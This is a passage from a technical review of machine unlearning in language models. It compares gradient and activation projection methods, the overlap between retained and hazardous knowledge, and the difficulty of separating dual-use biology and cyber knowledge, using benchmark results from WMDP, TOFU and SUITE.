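| CEU | 24.6 → 24.6 | 26.9 → 26.9 |
| WGA | 24.6 → 38.2 | 25.5 → 55.0 |

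With projection, gradient ascent reached chance on the cyber questions, but MMLU was still nine points below its original value, so the first-order guarantee had not prevented substantial damage. Without projection, WGA reduced the model to guessing on both tests. Projection restored nearly all of the MMLU score, but also most of the cyber score. This recovery doesn't prove that projection blocked the removal of cyber knowledge, because the low cyber score without projection may have reflected the general collapse more than any selective forgetting. Zhou and colleagues regard the weaker forgetting under NPO and WGA as a trade-off, and suggest that stronger penalties outside the protected subspace could strengthen it.

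One likely reason for the contrast with TOFU is that the models learned the knowledge at different stages of training. A short round of fine-tuning taught the model about TOFU's invented authors, whereas Zephyr learned about computer security during pretraining, along with its other knowledge. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) leaves TOFU and MUSE out of its tests because using knowledge added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is. Zhou and colleagues' experiments can't isolate this cause because the models and measures also differed between benchmarks.

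### Protecting a layer's inputs

Other methods protect each layer's input directions, as GPM does. They confine the update to the null space of the retained inputs, so multiplying a retained input by the update gives zero. *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration* (2024) applies this idea to classifiers and argues that performance on the remaining data stays approximately the same, assuming the weights change only slightly.

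Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, build the projector into a LoRA adapter. For a layer with frozen weights $W$ and input $h$, the output becomes

$$W'h = Wh + s\,BAPh,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are the trainable grids, $s$ is a fixed scale and $P$ removes the part of $h$ in the protected subspace. If $h$ lies entirely in that subspace, $Ph$ is zero and the adapter adds nothing, whatever values $B$ and $A$ take. Adam can't disturb this protection, because it changes $B$ and $A$ but not $P$. For a single layer, the protection therefore holds for updates of any size.

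The method, Null-Space Constrained Response-Specified Unlearning (NSRU), also specifies what the model should write after forgetting. Each question in the forget set comes with its original answer and a replacement that another language model wrote beforehand. The replacement gives a short reason for declining, then declines and suggests a safer topic. Training raises the probability of the replacement and uses gradient ascent to lower the probability of the original answer, while the model continues to train normally on the retain set.

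To find the protected subspace, Ju and colleagues record one input vector per retained example at each layer they adapt. They compute up to 128 principal components in the same way as GPM and keep enough to cover 90% of their combined energy. Each adapted layer's input has 4,096 dimensions, so they protect at most about 3% of them. They attach adapters to the attention weights, which move information between words, in the last 16 layers. The adapters don't alter the feed-forward (MLP) weights, where, according to Sondej and colleagues, models store most of their factual associations.

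On Zephyr-7B, NSRU lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 63.6% to 27.3% and MMLU from 57.7% to 56.5%. A separate run lowered WMDP cyber accuracy from 44.7% to 27.7% and left MMLU at 57.5%. Ju and colleagues also averaged the MMLU subjects closest to each hazardous domain, such as college biology and genetics. That average fell by one point in the biology run and by three in the cyber run, although an average can hide a large fall in one subject. WMDP accuracy stayed below 30% when they translated the questions or added prompts designed to get around safeguards, but these tests left the weights unchanged.

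The comparison with other methods is less informative than it looks, because the competing methods probably ran with unsuitable settings. In Ju and colleagues' tests, they all ended with MMLU scores between 23% and 36%. But when Li and colleagues applied RMU to the same model, MMLU fell by only one point, and in Zhou and colleagues' cyber test, NPO kept MMLU at 54.2%. Compared with the original RMU result, NSRU is only about four points better on biology, and its MMLU score is slightly lower.

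Removing parts of NSRU gives a better test of projection. Ju and colleagues did this on TOFU, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a 5% forget set. The full method reduced extraction strength on forgotten authors from 0.96 to zero. It scored 0.96 for how closely answers about retained authors matched the correct ones, and 0.69 for general usefulness. Replacing the projected LoRA adapter with an ordinary one lowered these scores to 0.90 and 0.61. Keeping projection but removing training on the retain set lowered them from the full method's levels to 0.30 and zero.

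Projection therefore helped, but training on the retain set accounted for most of the preservation of skills. This is hard to reconcile with the second premise, because confining the update to the null space should have preserved those skills without further training. The likely explanation is that the protected subspace only partly covers the retained inputs. If a tenth of an input's squared length lies outside the subspace, the component outside it is about 32% as long as the whole input, since $\sqrt{0.1}\approx 0.32$. The adapter can act on this component, and the gradient ascent objective has no lower bound that would stop the adapter from growing.

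NSRU still has to balance forgetting against retention. When Ju and colleagues increased the weight on training with retained data, the score for retained answers rose from 0.86 to 0.98, but the model's answers to forget-set questions resembled the replacements less closely. Gradient ascent on the original answers was also necessary. Without it, the model imitated the replacements very well, but extraction strength on the original answers remained at 0.83.

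### Filtering weights or activations

Protecting input directions may guard knowledge outside the retain set better or worse than protecting gradients of the whole model. In an appendix, Sondej and colleagues compared filtering an unlearning update in weight space with filtering it in activation space. They computed the update that would make Llama-3.2-1B unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, and examined its effect through one weight matrix. The update should also make the model unlearn a paraphrase of this fact (they call this transfer) without disrupting its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

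A third fact, that Rome is the capital of Italy, was used to decide what to filter out. One filter blocked updates to individual weights where they would harm the fact about Rome. The other removed whole rows and columns of the update, which is equivalent to removing entries from the layer's input activations and output gradients. Disruption to the fact about Madrid was 33% as large as transfer with the filter on individual weights, and 5% as large with the filter on rows and columns.

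The difference arises because each word contributes an outer product $\delta x^\top$ to the gradient. A large entry in the input $x$ therefore affects a whole column, and a large entry in $\delta$ affects a whole row. The facts about Rome and Madrid share many of these rows and columns, but the weights that matter most within them differ, so a filter that copies the pattern for Rome weight by weight misses some of the damage to Madrid.

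This is some reason to prefer methods that protect activations, because their protection may extend further beyond the sampled data. But the evidence comes from one fact and one matrix in a small model, and both filters remove individual entries, while the methods of Zhou and Ju remove components along directions that can mix many entries. Sondej and colleagues nevertheless conclude that projecting weight gradients is less selective than projecting in activation space.

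Protecting activations restricts the changes available for forgetting more than protecting gradients does, as with GPM and OGD. Zhou and colleagues object that computing and decomposing activation statistics in every layer is too computationally demanding for language models. Ju and colleagues reduced this demand by computing at most 128 directions per layer, once, before unlearning began.

### How far the guarantees reach

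For methods that project gradients, the guarantee covers only the first-order change. As Shamsian and colleagues explain, the weight settings that keep every retained example's loss exactly constant form a curved surface. If the model has $d$ weights and the retain set has $N$ examples with independent gradients, the surface has $d-N$ dimensions. Projection gives a direction tangent to this surface at the current point, but a straight step in that direction leaves the surface.

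Suppose the surface is a circle of radius 1. A single step of length 1 along the tangent ends about 1.41 from the centre. Ten steps of length 0.1, each along a newly computed tangent, end about 1.05 from the centre, and a hundred steps of length 0.01 end about 1.005 away. Following the surface exactly would require computing gradients for the whole retain set and correcting the weights after every step, which Shamsian and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

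Zhou and colleagues give a bound on this error. Without retained training, one projected step can raise the retained loss by at most

$$\frac{C}{2}\,\rho^2\,\|Pg_f\|^2,$$

where $C$ limits how quickly the gradient of the retained loss can change. Halving the step size divides the bound for each step by four, but covering the same distance takes twice as many steps, so the total is halved. Their answer to the remaining error is to train on retained data as well. They prove that this lowers the retained loss if the step is small enough, although this again covers only the retained loss that the method measures.

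Second-order effects are especially important at the start of unlearning because the retained loss is the KL divergence between the current model and the original, which measures how much their next-word probabilities differ. At that point the two models are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. Every direction then satisfies the first-order condition, including the most damaging ones. The method can identify directions to protect only after the model has begun to change.

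The guarantee also depends on the choice of layers. Zhou and colleagues apply projection only to the last few layers, the final normalisation step and the part that produces word probabilities, so the guarantee doesn't extend to changes in other weights. NSRU's protection covers only the inputs to the attention weights it adapts. NSRU also estimates the protected subspace from a single word position in each retained text, although the layers process every word. If an input falls partly outside the subspace, the adapter changes the layer's output, and later layers receive inputs that the estimate didn't include. Ju and colleagues claim only that the first-order effect is small when retained inputs lie close to the estimated subspace.

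If the retained data don't represent a skill, no choice of step size or layer will protect it. Zhou and colleagues address part of this problem by showing that the error from using a small batch depends on the angle between the batch's subspace and that of the full retain set. This helps if the full set is representative, and they list the need for such a set as a limitation of their method.

Shamsian and colleagues tested OrthoGrad with retained data from a different source than the training data. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and made it forget randomly chosen training images, but took the retained images from ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images fell from 82.0% to 68.4%. In a similar test with a classifier trained on ImageNet, where the retained images came from its own training data, accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 67.6%. The two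 tests used different images and classes, so the comparison is rough. Language model developers who use Wikitext as the retain set face a similar mismatch.

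## What happens when retained and hazardous knowledge overlap

Developers could reduce that mismatch by adding virology and network security texts to the retain set, but projection could then remove less hazardous knowledge. How much it can still remove depends on overlap, the degree to which retained and hazardous texts use the same directions in the model. Researchers measure overlap in several ways, and the same model can score high on one measure and low on another.

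### Measuring overlap

The measure closest to projection comes from Zhou and colleagues. They split the forget gradient $g_f$ into the part that survives projection, $Pg_f$, and the part that lies in the span of the retained gradients. Overlap is the length of the second part,

$$\|g_f - Pg_f\|,$$

which is zero exactly when the forget gradient is at right angles to every retained gradient. This length also grows with the gradient itself, so a share is easier to compare between models:

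$$s = \frac{\|g_f - Pg_f\|^2}{\|g_f\|^2}.$$

For a small step, the forgetting loss falls $1-s$ times as fast with projection as without it.

Principal angles compare two whole subspaces. *EASE* (Ding, Wu and Huang, 2026) uses them for image-and-text models that several organisations train together without pooling their data. Let the columns of $\Phi_f$ be orthonormal directions that span the main updates from the forget data, and let $\Phi_r$ do the same for the retained data. The singular values of $\Phi_f^\top\Phi_r$ are the cosines of the principal angles. Suppose the forget subspace is spanned by $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and the retained subspace by $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0.6,0.8)$. The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so the subspaces share one direction and their second principal angle is about 53 degrees. *EASE* erases only the forget directions that are nearly orthogonal to the retained subspace.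 When the paper compared the ten main update directions of each of ten participants, the average similarity between pairs of participants was 0.49, about halfway between fully separate and identical.

A third approach uses activations. Wybitul and colleagues averaged the final layer's activations over each of 1,024 texts and scaled every average to length one, so that each subject became a cloud of points. They compared the clouds with three statistics. The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within the clouds with the distance between them. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the clouds' average positions after a transformation that makes the result depend on their shapes as well. The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over 512 random directions.

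Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, add a measure that takes account of the retained loss's curvature $H_r$, which describes how steeply that loss rises in each direction. In linear regression, a forget example $x_f$ affects the output for a retained example $x_r$ in proportion to

$$x_r^\top H_r^{-1} x_f.$$

One measure of overlap is the dot product of two inputs, with more weight on directions that retained data seldom use. In a small network that unlearned one class of handwritten digits by gradient ascent with a retain term, predicted and actual changes in the outputs for retained images had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.59 for plain dot products. The measure was less useful on a language model with a billion weights. On the TOFU benchmark, its rank correlation with the disturbance to each retained example was only 0.26 to 0.49, about as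 good as using the example's loss or the length of its gradient.

### Why the measures disagree

Suppose a layer receives the same input $x$ from a hazardous text and a retained one. Judged by activations, the overlap is complete. But the gradients are $\delta_f x^\top$ and $\delta_r x^\top$, and their dot product is

$$(\delta_f^\top\delta_r)\,\|x\|^2.$$

If the two error vectors are at right angles, the gradients don't overlap. Gradient projection would then keep the whole forgetting update for this layer, while a method that protects input directions would remove all of it.

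Retained and hazardous activations can be far apart and still span the same subspace, so the distance between them can be a misleading measure of overlap. If retained activations cluster at $(1,0)$ and hazardous ones at $(-1,0)$, they are as far apart as vectors of length one can be. But both lie on the same line through the origin, so an edit that preserves the layer's response to the retained inputs can't change its response to the hazardous ones.

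Principal angles don't measure how much of the data lies along each direction. Nine of ten forget directions might have no overlap with the retained data, but if the tenth lies in the protected subspace and accounts for 99% of the forget gradient's squared length, projection removes that 99%. Overlap also rises as researchers protect more directions, even if the subjects have nothing in common, because a larger subspace captures more of a random vector.

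"Entanglement" can also refer to connections between facts. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) built graphs linking names that appear together in the Harry Potter books or in Wikipedia articles about US senators. They scored each question by the names it mentions and how close those names are to the most prominent ones. Before unlearning, models answered high-scoring questions better, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlation stayed positive, at 0.16 to 0.33, after unlearning with a method that trains the model to continue the text generically. After gradient ascent with a retain term, it turned negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, at −0.14 to −0.25.

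Well-connected facts were easier to remove with gradient ascent and harder to remove with the other method. Shah and colleagues suggest that such facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly. This overlap within the forget set may help forgetting, whereas overlap with the retain set limits projection.

### When almost nothing survives projection

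If the forget gradient lies entirely in the protected subspace, projection leaves no update to apply. Zhou and colleagues note this exception to their claim that projection doesn't weaken forgetting.

Exact containment should be rare for methods that project gradients, because a few thousand retained gradients span only a tiny part of a space with billions of dimensions. It is more likely for methods that protect a layer's inputs, which have only a few thousand dimensions. For both kinds of method, near-containment is the more realistic problem.

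In the earlier example of a layer with weights $(2,1)$ and protected direction $(1,0)$, the gradient $(0.6,0.8)$ kept 64% of its squared length after projection. A hazardous gradient of $(0.995,0.1)$ becomes $(0,0.1)$ and keeps only 1%, so forgetting starts at a hundredth of its unprotected speed. A step size 100 times larger would make up for this, but the update would then be ten times as long as the unprojected one. For methods that project gradients, the bound on second-order damage grows with the square of the update's length, so it would be 100 times as high as for an update of the original length. In general, if projection removes a fraction $s$ of the gradient's squared length, the update must be $1/\sqrt{1-s}$ times as long to make the same first-order progress.

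Zhao and colleagues found that projection reduced the effect of unlearning in small image classifiers. The outputs changed in roughly the direction predicted by their formula for unlearning without projection, but the changes were 7 to 15 times smaller than predicted.

Larger updates also do more damage to retained inputs that the protected subspace doesn't fully cover. Suppose a developer wants the example layer to output zero for the hazardous input $(0.995,0.1)$. The first weight must stay at 2, so the second has to fall from 1 to −19.9. The output for $(1,0)$ is still 2, but the output for a retained input of $(0.999,0.045)$ drops from 2.04 to 1.10, even though only 0.2% of that input's squared length lies outside the protected subspace. If the hazardous input were $(0.6,0.8)$, the second weight would only have to fall to −1.5, and the same retained output would drop to 1.93. Methods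 such as GPM and NSRU always leave some of the retained data unprotected, because they protect only enough directions to cover a chosen share of its energy.

### An experiment that varies the overlap

The most direct evidence that overlap causes damage comes from Wybitul and colleagues, who varied the overlap across six models. Each model has 254 million weights and was trained on text that was about 3.7% biology articles. To separate biology from the rest, they used selective gradient masking, a training method that steers knowledge of a subject into a small reserved set of weights. They applied it during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps, depending on the model.

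All three cloud statistics showed biology moving away from other subjects as that share rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the experiment is more like a comparison of two groups than a scale with six even steps. The distance between two sets of non-biology articles, measured as a control, also grew, but three to four times less than the distance between biology and the retained subjects.

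They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, none of which uses projection:

- Weighted gradient ascent pushes hardest on the words that the model predicts most confidently, and trains on the retain set at the same time.
- Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. Its objective doesn't include the forget set.
- RMU disturbs activations on the forget set and anchors them on the retain set.

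Wybitul and colleagues ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds. They compared the models at the point where biology loss had risen by 0.4 from each model's starting level. They stopped a run when its biology loss slightly exceeded that of a model trained without biology articles, since any further rise would reflect general damage. The table compares the most separated models with the one trained normally.

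| Unlearning method | Rise in loss on retained subjects | Rise in loss on adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges | Same order of models, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

The fourfold difference under RMU is less impressive than the one under weighted gradient ascent. RMU changed retained loss only about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularisation did, so the difference is between very small changes. The model with 20% masked training also did about as well under RMU as the most separated models, which doesn't fit a steady relationship between overlap and damage.

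The adjacent subjects were medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. They resemble the legitimate side of dual-use knowledge more closely than the retained subjects, which included history and geography. The algorithms never trained on adjacent articles, so nothing protected these subjects directly, and they were damaged more than the retained subjects. Masked training had also separated biology from the adjacent subjects only about two-thirds as much as from the retained ones. Even so, under weighted gradient ascent, separation reduced the damage to both groups by about the same amount. Wybitul and colleagues think RMU's effects on adjacent subjects were too small for the experiment to reveal an order, and don't conclude that none exists.

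Wybitul and colleagues concede that the training may have changed something besides the overlap. Masked training also concentrates biology in a few weights, and that alone may make the knowledge easier to remove. The experiment separated all of biology from other subjects, which is a much coarser division than separating hazardous virology from the rest of virology.

The results apply to projection only indirectly. The three methods can change shared directions, but doing so raises retained loss. Projection prevents most of those changes, so overlap should lead to weaker forgetting instead of higher retained loss.

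### When retained data alone choose the directions

In *CBD*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) encountered that problem while building a filter for models that users reach only through an online service. The filter leaves the main model unchanged and uses two copies of a small language model, one frozen and one trained on the forget set. If the copies respond very differently to a query, the query probably concerns the forget set, so the system sends it to the frozen small model instead of the main one.

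The trained copy should change its behaviour only on forget-set queries. Xie and colleagues first tried to do this with GPM's projector, built from retained inputs. Here the projected update teaches the copy the forget set instead of removing it, but the limit is the same because the copy can change only along directions outside the protected subspace.

Forget-set and retained questions in TOFU are hard to tell apart because they share so much wording. For example, both sets might include a question about whether an invented author's books have become films, with only the author differing. Larger forget sets contain more of these shared patterns. The table gives the probability that a random forget-set query receives a higher score than a random retained query, where 0.5 is chance.

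| Test | Directions chosen from retained data alone | Directions chosen from both sets |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 1% forget set | 0.956 | 0.993 |
| TOFU, 5% forget set | 0.582 | 0.987 |
| TOFU, 10% forget set | 0.478 | 0.960 |
| WMDP | 0.808 | 0.976 |

With the 10% forget set, the retain-only version caught 3.3% of forget-set queries, compared with 93% for the other version. Xie and colleagues conclude that projection based only on retained data "may become too conservative" when the retained and forget sets are similar. It removes directions that the sets share, including those along which forget-set queries would have produced a much stronger response.

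Their alternative allows some change along shared directions. For a small weight change $v$, the quantities $v^\top F_f v$ and $v^\top F_r v$ estimate how much the model's output probabilities change on the forget and retain sets. $F_f$ and $F_r$ are Fisher information matrices, which they compute from the gradients of individual examples. They choose the directions with the highest values of

$$\frac{v^\top F_f v}{v^\top(F_r+\mu I)v},$$

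where $\mu$ is a small positive constant that keeps the denominator above zero. A direction that changes forget-set outputs by 8 and retained outputs by 2 is then a good choice, though strict projection might forbid it. But if both sets respond equally in every direction, no choice of $v$ can change one without changing the other as much.

The experiment overstates the case against retain-only projection. The second version adds forget data, but it also replaces activations with gradients and selects useful directions instead of excluding protected ones. Any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement. The test also measures how well a filter detects queries, not how well a method removes knowledge from a model. The better version lowered the system's WMDP accuracy to 25.7%, but it also diverted harmless questions to the small model, which lowered MMLU from 59.0% to 52.7%.

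### Forgetting first and repairing the neighbours afterwards

Another response to overlap is to let unlearning damage the neighbouring knowledge and then restore it. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the retain set into adjacent examples, which resemble the forget set, and remote examples, which don't. Its main test uses a classifier that sorts the CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 groups, such as fish. The forget set is the aquarium fish, the other four kinds of fish are adjacent, and everything outside the fish group is remote.

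The first phase raises the loss on aquarium fish while holding the loss on remote images at its original value. It does not protect adjacent images, and training accuracy on the other fish fell from 100% to 0.1%. The second phase trains on those fish again. Before each step, it projects their gradient away from the gradients of the forgetting loss and the remote loss, which protects the forgetting while the model relearns the other fish.

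Plain projection did this poorly. It kept the average loss on aquarium fish steady, but the classifier began to recognise many of them again. Suppose two forgotten images each have a loss of 5. If training on similar fish lowers one loss to 0.1 and raises the other to 9.9, the average is still 5, but the classifier now recognises the first image. Cheng and colleagues therefore also protect the distribution of losses. They sort the losses from the end of the first phase, $b_i$, and the current losses, $a_i$, and compute

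$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

In the example, $W_2$ is 4.9, although the average hasn't changed. The forgetting loss in the second phase gives equal weight to the average loss and to $W_2^2$.

The table shows accuracy on test data, in per cent, before and after the full method.

| Dataset and forget set | Forget | Adjacent | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, aquarium fish | 90.0 → 2.3 | 80.0 → 78.2 | 85.3 → 81.1 |
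| Tiny ImageNet, dogs among mammals | 89.4 → 3.1 | 95.0 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 88.9 |
| CelebA, faces grouped by age and glasses | 81.4 → 25.5 | 89.9 → 75.1 | 90.8 → 92.4 |
| ToxiGen, toxic statements about LGBTQ people | 78.1 → 14.3 | 95.5 → 85.9 | 85.6 → 85.2 |

Reporting adjacent accuracy separately reveals damage that an average would hide. A competing method, DELETE, reduced accuracy on aquarium fish to 0.7% and kept remote accuracy at 82.1%, but its accuracy on the other fish was only 2.8%. Its average over all 99 retained classes would still be about 79%, because only four of them are fish.

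The two-phase method reduces the conflict between forgetting and retention but does not eliminate it. On CIFAR-100, removing the $W_2$ term raised accuracy on other fish from 78.2% to 87.0%, but it also raised accuracy on aquarium fish, the class to be forgotten, from 2.3% to 14.3%. A simpler method came fairly close to the full one. When Cheng and colleagues ran only the first phase and constrained the loss on the whole retain set, accuracy was 5.0% on aquarium fish, 72.8% on other fish and 84.1% on remote images. The second phase and its projection therefore raised accuracy on other fish by about five points and lowered it on remote images by three.

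These tests also differ greatly from removing knowledge from a language model. Three of the four use images, and the fourth uses a small text classifier that had learned from wrong labels to treat toxic statements about LGBTQ people as harmless. Unlearning in that case meant changing the classifier's answer from "harmless" to "toxic", the only other answer it could give.

A network retrained without any aquarium fish still classified 38.4% of the removed training images as fish, because it had learned about fish from the other four kinds. The two-phase method reduced this share to zero, so it suppressed answers that a network could reach from the retained images alone. A language model that keeps ordinary virology might similarly be able to work out some of the hazardous facts it has lost.

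Developers also have to decide which examples are adjacent. Cheng and colleagues found that the method tolerated mistakes in this choice. When they wrongly placed 20% of adjacent images in the remote set, test accuracy was 5.0% on aquarium fish and 77.3% on the other fish. Choosing adjacent images automatically, by how similar their features were to those of the forget set, worked about as well as using the official groups. In both tests, though, every photograph came with a label naming the kind of fish, so the forget and adjacent images could already be separated exactly.

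## Where the line runs in dual-use biology and cyber knowledge

Texts about viruses or software flaws don't come labeled for the forget set or the retain set, so developers have to sort them before they can use projection. Some kinds of knowledge are harder to sort than others.

### Three cases

Some facts are rare and useful mainly for harm, such as a laboratory detail that matters for building a weapon and for little else. These facts clearly fall on the hazardous side of the line, and legitimate users lose little if the model forgets them. But listing them for removal is awkward, because experts would have to collect the most dangerous facts in one place. Li and colleagues deliberately kept such facts out of WMDP.

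Someone who can grow microbes can make a vaccine or a weapon, and someone who can find flaws in software can repair or exploit them. The difference is the person's intent, which sorting texts cannot capture. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a weapon, so the question fits neither the set of knowledge to remove nor the set to keep. Removing a skill may also make the model less safe. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid them in new settings.

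Finally, harmless facts can become hazardous in combination. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model could reconstruct a security exploit from basic programming concepts. Those concepts belong in the retain set, so projection would protect all the knowledge the model needs to rebuild the ability that the developer wants to remove.

### Whether removing facts removes a capability

Barez and colleagues build a general argument on this last case. They argue that a piece of knowledge is fairly localised in a model, whereas a capability combines many pieces, often from different subjects, and is spread more widely through the weights. After a developer deletes particular facts, the model can still rebuild the capability from what remains. It could also find an alternative, such as another way to synthesise a chemical from different starting materials.

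They rank the targets of unlearning by difficulty. Individual training examples are the easiest, followed by general knowledge that many documents share. Knowledge whose safety depends on context is harder still, as are abilities that can't be traced to particular training examples. They conclude that unlearning suits data removal better than capability control, and that developers should look for other ways to control capabilities. They base this on how models seem to work and offer no experiment that measures how often a model rebuilds what unlearning removed.

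Unlearning could still be worthwhile if it made misuse harder. Suppose a harmful project needs ten pieces of information and the model has lost one. The user must first notice the gap, which may be difficult because an unlearned model may give a confident wrong answer, and then find the missing piece elsewhere. A trained virologist might manage this easily, but a novice might not. This argument is compatible with the position of Barez and colleagues, who accept unlearning as one part of a broader set of safeguards.

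Much then depends on whether someone could work out the missing piece. Nobody can deduce the result of a laboratory measurement from a textbook, but a capable model may be able to deduce a step that follows from general principles. A model with web access might look up either. The reply is therefore more convincing for rare facts that are hard to find or deduce than for combinations of textbook knowledge.

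### How general text hides the damage

Researchers often avoid drawing a line by choosing retained data far from the hazard. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses Wikitext, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses Wikidata, a large collection of general facts. Both check for damage with MMLU.

The average loss on such a retain set can barely change even when the model gets much worse at the neighbouring science. Suppose one retained passage in 1,000 concerns virology, and unlearning raises the loss on those passages by 2. The model now gives the correct next word in them about a seventh of its former probability, but the average retained loss rises by only 0.002. Projection can also fail to protect virology, because an energy threshold may exclude directions that so few retained passages use.

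*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU. They took keywords from 200 texts in WMDP's biology forget set and had a language model write harmless questions around them. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10. The average fell from 7.85 before unlearning to 4.50 afterwards, and 46% of the answers after unlearning received the lowest score, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. For example, the unlearned model couldn't give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology. MMLU accuracy again fell by only about one point.

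In the same experiments, Ko and colleagues trained another model to search for questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, and 98.7% of the answers to the final 75 questions received the lowest score. Because the search selected for failures, this figure doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would get such an answer.

Ko and colleagues' filtering also casts doubt on the forget set. They began with 1,000 questions and discarded any that were invalid or that a forget-set text could help answer, which left 105. They think so few survived because the forget set's biology papers contain a lot of harmless material. If so, the developers had marked ordinary biology for removal before running any algorithm.

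Adding the damaged knowledge to the retain set did not fully repair it in an experiment by Ko and colleagues. They used another model, a forget set of 50 harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons, and an unlearning method based on gradient ascent. In each of three rounds, they added some of the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. The average score on questions close to the forget set rose from 3.45 to 6.15, fell to 2.45, then rose to 4.66. After every round, a new search still found questions on which the model averaged about 1.1.

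*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) makes the same criticism of projection. A protected subspace built from generic text may preserve trivia and common coding skills but fail to protect harmless science closely related to the hazard. Ronchetti instead builds the subspace from harmless questions that match the hazardous ones. This protects the right material, but the retained data is then likely to overlap most with the hazard.

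### How far the damage spreads

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how damage changes with distance from the forget set. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately, using three algorithms on each of two models. Their measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

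Gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity 5.2-fold on the forget sets, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on other topics. The order was the same for every algorithm and model. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the three groups of passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points, respectively. Gradient ascent had no retain term here, which partly explains the large changes. NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity on the forget sets by at most 65%.

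Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before any unlearning took place. For a forget set $f$ and another set of passages $e$, they predicted

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity of } e \text{ after}/\text{before})}{\log(\text{perplexity of } f \text{ after}/\text{before})}.$$

A value of 0 means that $e$ was not damaged, and a value of 1 means that it was damaged as much as the forget set. The average changes under gradient ascent give values of about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

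Su and colleagues predicted $\rho$ from 80 features of the texts, such as their length and the similarity of their content. On topics left out of the training data, the best of three statistical models explained 53% to 87% of the variation, depending on the algorithm and language model. The most informative feature was the distance between the two sets' average positions in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together.

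It is less clear how well the method ranks cases by risk. For UNDIAL, Su and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 in one place but 0.59 on Llama in another, apparently under the same test conditions.

A developer could still use such predictions to decide where to add retained data. For dual-use subjects, though, they mostly confirm the worry, because harmless virology is very close to hazardous virology. Su and colleagues did not test RMU or projection, and their ten topics were well separated, unlike harmless and hazardous virology.

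### Writing the boundary into the data

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting and retention as two very unequal generalisation problems. A model must forget a short list of facts, however someone asks about them, and retain everything else. The paper's benchmark, SUITE, covers four topics, including the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, with 25 facts to forget in each.

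SUITE tests each fact with direct, reverse and indirect questions. For example, a direct question is how many seconds after launch Challenger broke apart, and the reverse is which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. The indirect question refers to the event only as "the disaster of January 1986". A fact counts as forgotten only if no phrasing reveals it.

The retained questions come in 16 tiers of increasing distance from the topic. The nearest tier covers other facts about the same subject, such as the year of Challenger's first flight. Other questions reuse a word from the forget set in an unrelated sense, such as "Challenger" in Challenger Deep, part of an ocean trench.

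The table shows results, in percentages, for Llama-3.2-3B after it unlearned all four topics one after another. Peleg and colleagues propose JensUn++, which trains the model to decline questions about the forgotten facts and to match its original output probabilities on retained questions.

| Model | Target facts still revealed | Nearest retained facts | Most distant retained facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
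| Before unlearning | 95.0 | 44.0 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 38.0 | 17.3 | 47.0 | 57.2 |
| NPO | 29.0 | 24.0 | 45.4 | 58.2 |
| JensUn++ | 3.0 | 38.7 | 54.6 | 57.8 |

After gradient ascent, the model failed more than half of the questions about the most closely related facts that it had previously answered correctly, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point. JensUn++ did much better at both removing the targeted knowledge and keeping the related facts, but a model that declines to answer may still hold the knowledge in its weights.

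The choice of data mattered about as much as the choice of algorithm. On the Challenger topic, Peleg and colleagues compared SUITE with a simpler training set that had only direct questions to forget and no retained facts about the shuttle itself. Average retained accuracy was 51.1% before unlearning. After gradient ascent with a retain term, it was 23.8% with the simpler set and 45.2% with SUITE. SUITE also reduced the share of target facts that some phrasing still revealed, from 16% to 4%. RMU failed with either set. Direct questions revealed at most 8% of the target facts, but testing with the other phrasings as well revealed all of them.

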